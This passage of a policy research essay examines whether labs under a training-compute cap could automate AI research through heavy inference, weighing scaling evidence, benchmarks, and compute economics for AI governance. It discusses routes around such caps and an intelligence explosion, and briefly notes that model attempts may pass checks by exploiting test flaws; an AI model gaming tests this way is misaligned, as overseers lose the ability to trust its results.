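# Whether heavy spending on inference could automate AI research while training compute is capped

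## What a cap on training compute limits, and the argument that it leaves a way round

A cap on training compute limits how much calculation a company may use to create an AI model. It is appealing because companies and regulators can measure compute, though no one can measure intelligence in the same way, and because for years models trained with more compute were more capable. But the cap does not limit how much compute a company uses to run existing models, including for AI research. If running them on a large enough scale could automate that research, AI progress might speed up sharply while every training run stayed within the cap.

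### How a model is made and run

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set in two stages. In pre-training, they run trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjust the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly or reasoning that reaches the right result in mathematics. After that, the parameters stay fixed, and every use of the model is called inference. The model produces its answer one token at a time, with a new pass through the parameters for each token.

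Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses a common approximation for training compute, C = 6ND, or six operations per parameter (N) for each training token (D). In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives rough figures of 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, which works out at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer takes some 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, thirty billion times less than the training run. But popular models give a great many answers, and Ord notes that the total compute used to run a commercial frontier model usually overtakes the total used to train it.

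A developer can also use more compute on each answer, which is generally called test-time scaling. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, "reasoning" models have written out long chains of intermediate steps before replying, and their scores on hard mathematics rise with the length of the chain. A developer can also run many attempts and keep the best one, or have several copies of a model work together.

### Two forms of cap

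Laboratories use their chips for more than training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference (coding and research agents, for instance) and external deployment. A cap on training compute applies to the first three. Experiments often involve training small models, but a limit on the size of runs affects them only if a run exceeds it.

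A size cap limits the compute used in any single training run. Suppose the cap is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run on its list. (Laboratories seldom disclose these figures, so larger runs may well exist.) The largest run allowed would then be the same size next year and ten years from now.

A growth cap limits how fast training runs can get bigger. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes keeping growth in training compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 1.6. A laboratory that starts with a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could use nearly 8 × 10²⁶ the following year and 5 × 10²⁷, ten times the original amount, after five years.

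Without a cap, training compute has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020 (0.7 orders of magnitude), doubling every 5.2 months. Another five years at that rate would make training runs about 3,000 times larger. Growth may slow even without a cap. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past scaling to longer training runs, and expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027 because those over about nine months make little economic sense.

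By a rough calculation, a cap on the size of each training run would still leave the owner of a large data centre with most of its computing power for other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable round number for training, the site could finish a run at a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. Its owner could use the chips for anything except a bigger run during the other 355 days of the year.

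Current laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute, but they don't cap that compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared regimes of this kind and found none that attaches an obligation to inference, although the EU's code of practice requires developers to consider inference when they assess a model. Caps are still only proposals, and some would cover more than training, such as the limit on a company's total R&D compute in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* or the limit on which models may automate research in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a statement in which employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to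 help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

### Inference at deployment and inference during training

Whether a cap covers extra inference depends on what the laboratory does with the output. In the February 2025 essay, Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. Inference at deployment means spending more compute when a finished model responds to a request. Inference during training means letting a model think at length and training a model on the results, so that the new model can do with little compute what the old one could do only with a great deal. Ord points out in the follow-up report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), that inference during training counts as training compute under the EU AI Act. A cap drafted along the same lines would also count it, but would not count inference at deployment.

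Ord illustrates the way round a cap with a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. He expected the problem to appear first where someone applies a very large multiplier, perhaps 100,000, to a small number of important tasks. A laboratory's own research fits that description fairly well. Ord was writing mostly about deployment to outside customers, but the same mechanism applies when a laboratory uses the model itself.

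By October 2025 Ord had become more cautious. The essay had a heading about "breaking" governance by compute thresholds, whereas the report's heading was about complicating it, because the techniques for using more inference tend to hit plateaus and the most heavily trained models benefit from them too. Ruiloba Portilla, on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked both of Ord's routes against public data. Models with more training compute stayed ahead at any given inference budget, and performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, which weakens the worry about deployment. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. The route through training data was harder to dismiss, because the cost of producing good reasoning traces is falling fast. However, the scores came from benchmarks in science, mathematics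 and similar subjects, and a laboratory trying to get round a cap would need models that are good at AI research.

### What an intelligence explosion would be

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of ordinary AI progress into months or less.

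In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed and all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code. A laboratory can use these in its research almost at once, whereas better hardware has to be manufactured first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out this scenario in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and much of the later discussion builds on it.

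A training cap differs somewhat from a fixed stock of chips. A laboratory under a cap can keep buying chips, so its inference budget, which is fixed in the software model, can grow. But the cap is stricter in another way, because it rules out the enormous training run that a laboratory with a fixed stock could still do by using more of its chips or training for more months.

### The argument in four premises

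Put together, the case that a cap leaves a way round looks like this:

1. With enough inference, an existing model can do research that it could not do cheaply.
2. A laboratory can afford that much inference for its own research, although customers could not afford it for theirs.
3. The research makes models more capable without larger training runs.
4. The gains compound fast enough to accelerate progress.

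The conclusion depends on all four. If the compounding alone failed, the laboratory would still get better models than the cap's designers intended, but there would be no explosion.

Longer thinking could plausibly substitute for a better model in AI research. Ord suggests that extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer objectively and where people themselves need a long time. A good deal of AI research meets both conditions. Researchers can measure, for example, whether a new training method lowers a model's error. Eth and Davidson accept that the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence. Models and human experts designed AI experiments under a fixed allowance of chip time for running them, and the tokens a model used for thinking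 did not count against it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outdid the best human attempts at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that spending as much on the model as on the experts could improve its results substantially, which is the argument's premise on a small scale.

The claim that a laboratory can afford heavy inference depends on it asking far fewer questions than its customers do. Doubling the inference behind every customer request would noticeably raise a company's costs. Ord calculates for Forethought that a laboratory could spend as many tokens on a single question as the model saw in pre-training, which is trillions, before appreciably affecting its overall compute budget. An answer can also be worth more to the laboratory than to a customer, because the laboratory can use a better training method in every later model. Laboratories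 have large budgets, too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a research programme consists of a great many questions, so the single-question case makes heavy inference look more affordable than it would be.

Research can still raise capability under a cap, because the cap limits the number of operations in a training run and better methods get more out of each operation. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025, with considerable uncertainty, that efficiency was doubling roughly every six months, both in training models and in running them. At that pace, after a year a run at the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling would match one that needed 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old methods, without exceeding the cap. However, that progress came in years when training runs were growing quickly, and some of it may have depended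 on that growth.

Compounding is the most speculative part. Eth and Davidson explain it with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed set of chips, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress keeps slowing. If instead each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on. In theory, progress then becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would apply well before that. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling requires less or more than twice the research of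 the one before.

Economists express this as r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and an explosion requires r above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But that period begins only once AI has taken over all of AI R&D, and the historical data behind the estimates are thin. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible but reached no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. Toner and colleagues also warn that new evidence may not settle the matter, since each camp can explain away what the other takes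 as support for its view.

Two objections are especially strong against a laboratory that relies on models reasoning at great length. First, long reasoning takes time, and extra chips do little to speed it up when each step depends on the result of the last. Ord shows that growth cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Second, the inference budget is finite, so a model that uses a hundred times more compute on each task can take on only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips.

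## How much capability extra inference buys from a model that cannot grow

A laboratory that has reached the cap can still run its best model for longer on a problem, run it many times on the same problem, or have many copies work together. How much these methods help varies enormously by type of problem and depends heavily on whether the laboratory can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

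### Longer reasoning

A model makes one pass through its parameters per token, so if it answers a hard question straight away, it has only a few passes to work out the answer. If it first writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning, it has ten thousand passes, and each can build on everything before it. The model can break the problem into parts, try something, notice a mistake and go back. Models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful reasoning.

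Each further improvement of the same size takes more tokens than the last. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord plotted the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, against the number of tokens it generated on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. On the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, generating 30 times as many tokens added 28 percentage points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. Another 19 points would take another tenfold increase, and the line has to flatten before it reaches 100%.

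A model's context window also limits how much text it can take into account at once. A developer can get around this limit by having the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to let single attempts run for up to 30 million tokens, with a new summary whenever the text in use passed 130,000 tokens.

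### Repeated attempts, and why cheap checking matters

A laboratory can make many separate attempts at a problem instead of one long one, and keep any that work. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a problem that a model solves 1% of the time, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%.

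The laboratory still has to find the successful attempt. If it cannot check the attempts and picks one of the three hundred at random, its chance of being right is 1%, the same as with a single attempt. It could take the most common answer instead, but that fails whenever the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the right answer.

An unreliable check is not much better than none. Suppose a model is right once in a hundred attempts, and the check accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In a hundred attempts, it accepts on average one right answer and about five wrong ones, so about one accepted answer in six is right. A thousand attempts produce ten right answers and about fifty accepted wrong ones, which is the same proportion. Beyond a certain point, more attempts do not help, and the laboratory needs a better check.

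Checking also has to take little compute, because every attempt needs it. Running a set of software tests may take seconds. If the only check is an experiment that takes a thousand chip-hours, checking three hundred attempts takes 300,000 chip-hours, however little compute the model uses to produce them.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes the model can solve every problem given enough attempts. Suppose the model averages 1% because it solves half of the problems 2% of the time and never solves the other half. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it would then solve 43% of them instead of 63%, and no number of attempts would get it past 50%. In cases like this, the share of problems solved appears to rise steadily with more attempts and then levels off.

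McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much feedback helps models that can submit answers repeatedly. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, resubmission added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

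Even the results without feedback somewhat overstate what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even though the model didn't know which one was. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models would reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so models can do part of the checking themselves.

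### Teams of agents

When copies of a model work as a team, one copy, the lead agent, typically divides up the task, gives the parts to the other copies, called subagents, and combines their results. Each copy has its own context window, so the team can work with far more material than a single copy could, and the copies can work at the same time. But coordination can go wrong if the lead agent divides the task badly or a subagent leaves out something that another one needed.

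In a review quoted by Willison (2026), the developer Theo Browne found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could bring in many subagents on long tasks and manage them fairly well. But two hours into building a video game level, it stopped to ask him which of two obscurely named video files an internal reviewer was writing to.

Measurements of what teams add are harder to find. McFadyen and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement, in which ten copies share a fixed budget of tokens and don't communicate. The success rate on Humanity's Last Exam was 61%, compared with 42% when one copy had the whole budget. The gain was much smaller on tasks that need a long series of actions, at about 6 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and about 3 points each on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. All these gains assume a perfect check for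 correct answers, because a task counts as solved if any of the ten attempts is right.

Newer models gained less from having their work split into several short attempts. The three newest models to show this effect, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with a single long one. An attempt has to be long enough to make progress, and these models made better use of the length. This is a problem for a laboratory that wants quick results, because it can run more copies of a model much more easily than it can make one copy run faster.

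### What much larger budgets achieved

In the same paper's main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, received far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. The gains below are averages across the six models, in percentage points. Because the token budgets grew by very different amounts, the last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

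| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

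On this measure, Terminal-Bench looks much closer to FrontierMath than its small raw gain suggests, although the figure is extrapolated from an increase of just over a third. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit. In a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI points out in its summary of the work that the reported score in such cases is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The FrontierMath result is less reliable than it looks because it is based on twelve problems and the gains varied widely between models.

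On SWE-Bench Pro, automatic tests and feedback were not enough to make extra inference useful: nearly doubling the token budget achieved almost nothing. In the runs with feedback, 31% of attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, while only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Extra inference helps only when the model keeps producing different ideas to test, which these models had stopped doing.

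Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks more reliably. They also used fewer tokens on some benchmarks, but this improvement was less consistent. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of their successors. A laboratory that could only spend more on an existing model would have missed some of this progress.

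McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, with no elaborate search and no tools built for a particular benchmark. A laboratory that needed the answers would try harder, so its results would probably plateau at a higher level than theirs.

### How much inference replaces a tenfold cut in training compute

The idea that inference can substitute for training is older than reasoning models. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as code that has to pass automatic tests, they thought six orders of magnitude more inference might replace three orders of magnitude of training compute.

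Ruiloba Portilla compared the general rule with results from more recent models. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, which runs benchmarks, and most training compute estimates came from Epoch AI. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

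To score 0.70 on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The post gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave.

The increase in compute is smaller than the increase in tokens, because a smaller model does less calculation for each token. The standard way to get the most out of a given amount of training compute is to increase a model's parameters and its training data together. A model with a tenth of the training compute then has roughly a third of the parameters, so 14 times as many tokens take only about four and a half times as much compute.

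In practice, using a smaller model may save much less compute per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as its gpt-oss-20b, but each model uses only some of its parameters for each token, 5.1 billion in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would therefore take about ten times as much compute. Very long reasoning takes even more compute per token, because the model has to refer back to more text for each new one.

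These exchange rates describe a single step. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷, which takes three steps. If the rate stayed the same, the model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens at 1.2 orders of magnitude per step, or 16,000 times as many at 1.4. Ord's multiplier of 10,000 is between the two. But there is little reason to expect the rate to stay the same, because Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every half-year of releases.

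The two gpt-oss models also show that a smaller model doesn't always gain as much from extra thinking. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it to solve with some extra thought. AI research is more like scientific programming than customer service, so these results make it less likely that a small model could replace a large one by thinking for longer.

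The data have serious weaknesses. Ruiloba Portilla compared models that different companies built at different times, so if the models with more training compute were also newer, better methods would explain part of their advantage. The training compute for most closed models is an outside estimate. The plateaus also apply to single runs of each benchmark. Ruiloba Portilla left repeated sampling with a filter for future work, although Villalobos and Atkinson expected that method to allow by far the largest tradeoff between inference and training compute.

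### Thinking for longer than in training

One likely reason for the plateaus is that models have had little practice with very long reasoning. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) considers a model whose reasoning in training never exceeded 100,000 tokens. The model's performance might stop improving beyond that length, or it might keep improving at a million or even a billion tokens, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 probably could not do this, and laboratories seem to have begun to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some subjects.

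The definition allows for a few unusually large training tasks. Let N be the compute per task such that 99% of training compute goes to tasks using N or less. Any improvement from using more than N at test time counts as extrapolation. Without this allowance, a single enormous training task would raise the maximum, even though the model could have learned little from it.

Tillman then measures extrapolation in two ways. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving, so a model that stops improving at twenty times N has a ceiling of 20. The slope is the improvement beyond N divided by the improvement the earlier trend predicts. If f is the curve fitted to performance up to N, performance at a larger amount of compute C equals f(N) + s × [f(C) − f(N)], where s is the slope. Suppose a model gains ten points for every tenfold increase in compute up to N. At a hundred times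 N, the trend predicts another twenty points. If the model gains ten, its slope there is 0.5, and if it gains nothing, its slope is zero.

Extrapolation from short tasks to long ones matters more under a cap, because practice on long tasks uses training compute. Suppose a model with 10¹² parameters makes a million attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, generating them all takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a tiny part of an allowance of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each takes a billion tokens, the total is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the entire allowance. The laboratory could make fewer attempts, but then the model would have fewer to learn from. To get useful work out of a billion tokens of thought, the laboratory would probably have to train the model on much shorter tasks and hope that the ability carries over to longer ones.

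Tillman expects it to carry over better as models improve at managing long contexts and teams of agents, and thinks that many ceilings may be in the thousands or higher. This is hard for outsiders to check, because only the laboratories know how much compute their models used per task in training. The continuing gains in the AISI tests might come from extrapolation or from training on longer tasks.

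### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released some useful evidence on how much a model can improve when its pre-training hardly changes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same data from OpenAI's own code. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce the loss, so the measure leaves out whatever a model gains by thinking.

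Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

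| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI has a similar index, on which o1 and o3 get about the same scores. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 22 points would be about a year and a half of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, still scored 12 points below o3.

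OpenAI's figures show little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from this that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement.

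Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show a weaker version of the same pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models to their pre-training loss and release date. At a given loss, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a wide uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result would hold for closed models or for laboratories that had no other way to improve.

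All this shows that a model can improve a great deal without better pre-training, but not that inference alone would have been enough. OpenAI also gave o3 much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, and that counts as training compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain. But this training also taught o3 to think for longer, and the scores may reflect both. Epoch AI calculates its own index from each model's best result across different levels of thinking effort. If Anthropic does the same, the 22-point gain can't show how much the training and the extra tokens each contributed.

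### How much came from longer thinking

Ord tried to estimate how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement came from reinforcement learning itself and how much from writing more tokens. He compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called 3.6), which he assumed Anthropic had used as the starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then looked at how far below that line the earlier model fell. That gap is what reinforcement learning added at equal length. The rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score, came from writing more.

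On the hard MATH problems, reinforcement learning added 6 points at equal length and longer reasoning added 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA-Diamond and 92% on a mock version of the AIME. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to each source. They compared the old model with the new one with the new model's thinking switched off. Even then, the new model wrote about twice as much as the old one, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from extra inference.

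The weakest assumption in Ord's calculation is the one about the starting model. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet have nearly the same pre-training loss, according to oaoage, while their capability scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140. This fits the assumption, though different starting models could also have similar losses. A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only one early reasoning model and three benchmarks, all in mathematics and science.

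Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds mostly to Ord's later argument that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The estimate comes largely from charts that OpenAI published with o1, which had no numbers on their compute axes, although Ord found later models broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI considers this evidence thin. The returns also depend on the method. In one study, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one. The cost of reaching any given level of capability also falls quickly, so heavy inference may be only a temporary burden.

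Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a problem by using more inference, this is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning. It thinks Ord may have understated the returns to inference, because the estimates mostly leave out methods such as taking the best of many attempts. But it adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference. These tasks usually also need long chains of steps, so they require both the training and heavy inference each time a model does them.

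A cap on training compute lets a laboratory run its models for longer on each problem, but it restricts the training that makes longer thinking productive. The first reasoning models needed little of this training compared with their pre-training, so they would have fitted easily under a cap. However, a laboratory that already has a good reasoning model has made most of that initial gain and can't repeat it just by using more tokens.

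### Which research tasks are likely to benefit

Some AI research work is close to ideal for heavy inference. If a laboratory wants a piece of training code to run faster, a model can propose thousands of versions, and a computer can check within minutes whether each one gives the same results and how long it takes. Debugging is often similar, as is mathematics that a proof checker can verify. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider their feedback condition most realistic where code execution or formal proofs can provide the feedback, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

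Even here, the check has to measure the right thing, because with thousands of attempts, some may pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, for instance by running fast only on the inputs the test uses. The results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that on ordinary engineering tasks, a good model may stop producing new ideas long before it uses up its token budget.

New training methods are a harder case. A model can suggest a hundred changes to how a laboratory trains its models, and the laboratory can test each one by training a small model with it. These tests use chips that could be running more AI researchers, and they aren't fully reliable, because a change that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one. As with the unreliable check described earlier, most of the changes that pass may be wrong. Longer reasoning might still help by improving the suggestions before they are tested,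 so that each attempt is more likely to succeed. At a 10% success rate, a laboratory needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, it needs about 300.

The benefits of extra inference are least certain for choosing what to work on. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and the result may depend on many other decisions. HealthBench is an imperfect analogy, but it also required the model to exercise judgement without a clear right answer, and an inference budget hundreds of times larger barely improved performance. Jaffe and Sherburn's results on designing experiments are more encouraging, but they came from a model that used little inference for its own thinking, and the benefit of using much more is still a prediction.

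## What a laboratory can pay per task, and how many AI researchers its budget runs

Even when longer thinking improves a research result, a laboratory has to decide whether the improvement is worth the computing power. It can justify spending more per task on some of its own research than almost any customer would pay. But its budget is limited, so the more thinking each AI researcher needs, the fewer it can run.

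### What customers pay and what a research result is worth

A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays about 66 cents a day. If a company used a thousand times as much inference on every question and charged in proportion, the subscriber would pay about $660 a day, or $240,000 a year. Some customers pay more for better answers. Ord noted in 2025 that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference. But few people have questions worth hundreds of dollars a day, and the answer to one subscriber's question is seldom much use to another.

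A laboratory pays only once to find a better training method or faster code for serving customers, and can then use it in every later model or answer. Suppose a laboratory spends $12 billion a year on compute to serve customers. Code that cuts the cost of each answer by 1% would save it $120 million a year. If a $100,000 run has a 1-in-100 chance of finding that code, the expected saving is $1.2 million a year. Even with a 1-in-1,200 chance, the expected saving over one year would cover the cost of the run.

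A cap makes better training methods especially valuable, because the laboratory can't simply make its next training run bigger instead.

Anthropic has already spent about $100,000 of model usage on a single result, though in cryptography rather than AI research. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one human researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which two years of expert review had failed to do. The model took 60 hours, so the usage cost nearly $1,700 an hour.

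This is good evidence that a laboratory will pay such a price, but weaker evidence that the results are usually worth it. Anthropic was reporting a success, and if nine similar runs had found nothing, the result would have cost $1 million in total. An attack on a signature scheme is also easier to check than a new way of training models. A drug company might also pay $100,000 for the right answer, but a laboratory has the advantage that it pays only what the chips cost, without another company's profit margin, and can use many of the answers to improve its own models.

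### What else the chips could do

A run is worth buying when the expected value of its result exceeds both its price and the value of the best other use of the same chips. The price matters if the laboratory would have to rent chips specially for the run. If the chips are already under contract, the laboratory pays the rent either way, so only the other uses matter, such as answering customers, testing research ideas or training models.

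Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what lost sales would cost. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that spending went on serving customers. So each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in more than five dollars of revenue.

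At that ratio, an internal run that uses $100,000 of chip time displaces over $500,000 of sales. The run in the earlier example would then need about a 1 in 220 chance of success to be worthwhile, instead of 1 in 1,200. The ratio is an average, and the true loss could be a good deal smaller, because the displaced customers may pay less than others, some chips may be idle at quiet times, and not all of the lost revenue would have been profit.

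Customers do seem to be queuing for compute, however. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, although the two are hard to compare directly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment. A laboratory that takes chips away from its customers is therefore probably giving up sales.

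A laboratory could rent more chips instead, but extra capacity at short notice can be expensive. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed the decline in its margin mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

A cap would change this calculation by ruling out bigger training runs, one of the competing uses for the chips. A laboratory would then give up less by using those chips for its own research. How much less depends on the next-best use. If customers were waiting, the laboratory could sell most of the spare capacity, so internal inference would still have a high opportunity cost. If every laboratory had spare chips at once, compute prices might fall, making research cheaper. Experiments would also compete for the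 chips, and they may be worth more than additional inference.

### Anthropic's compute budget

According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year.

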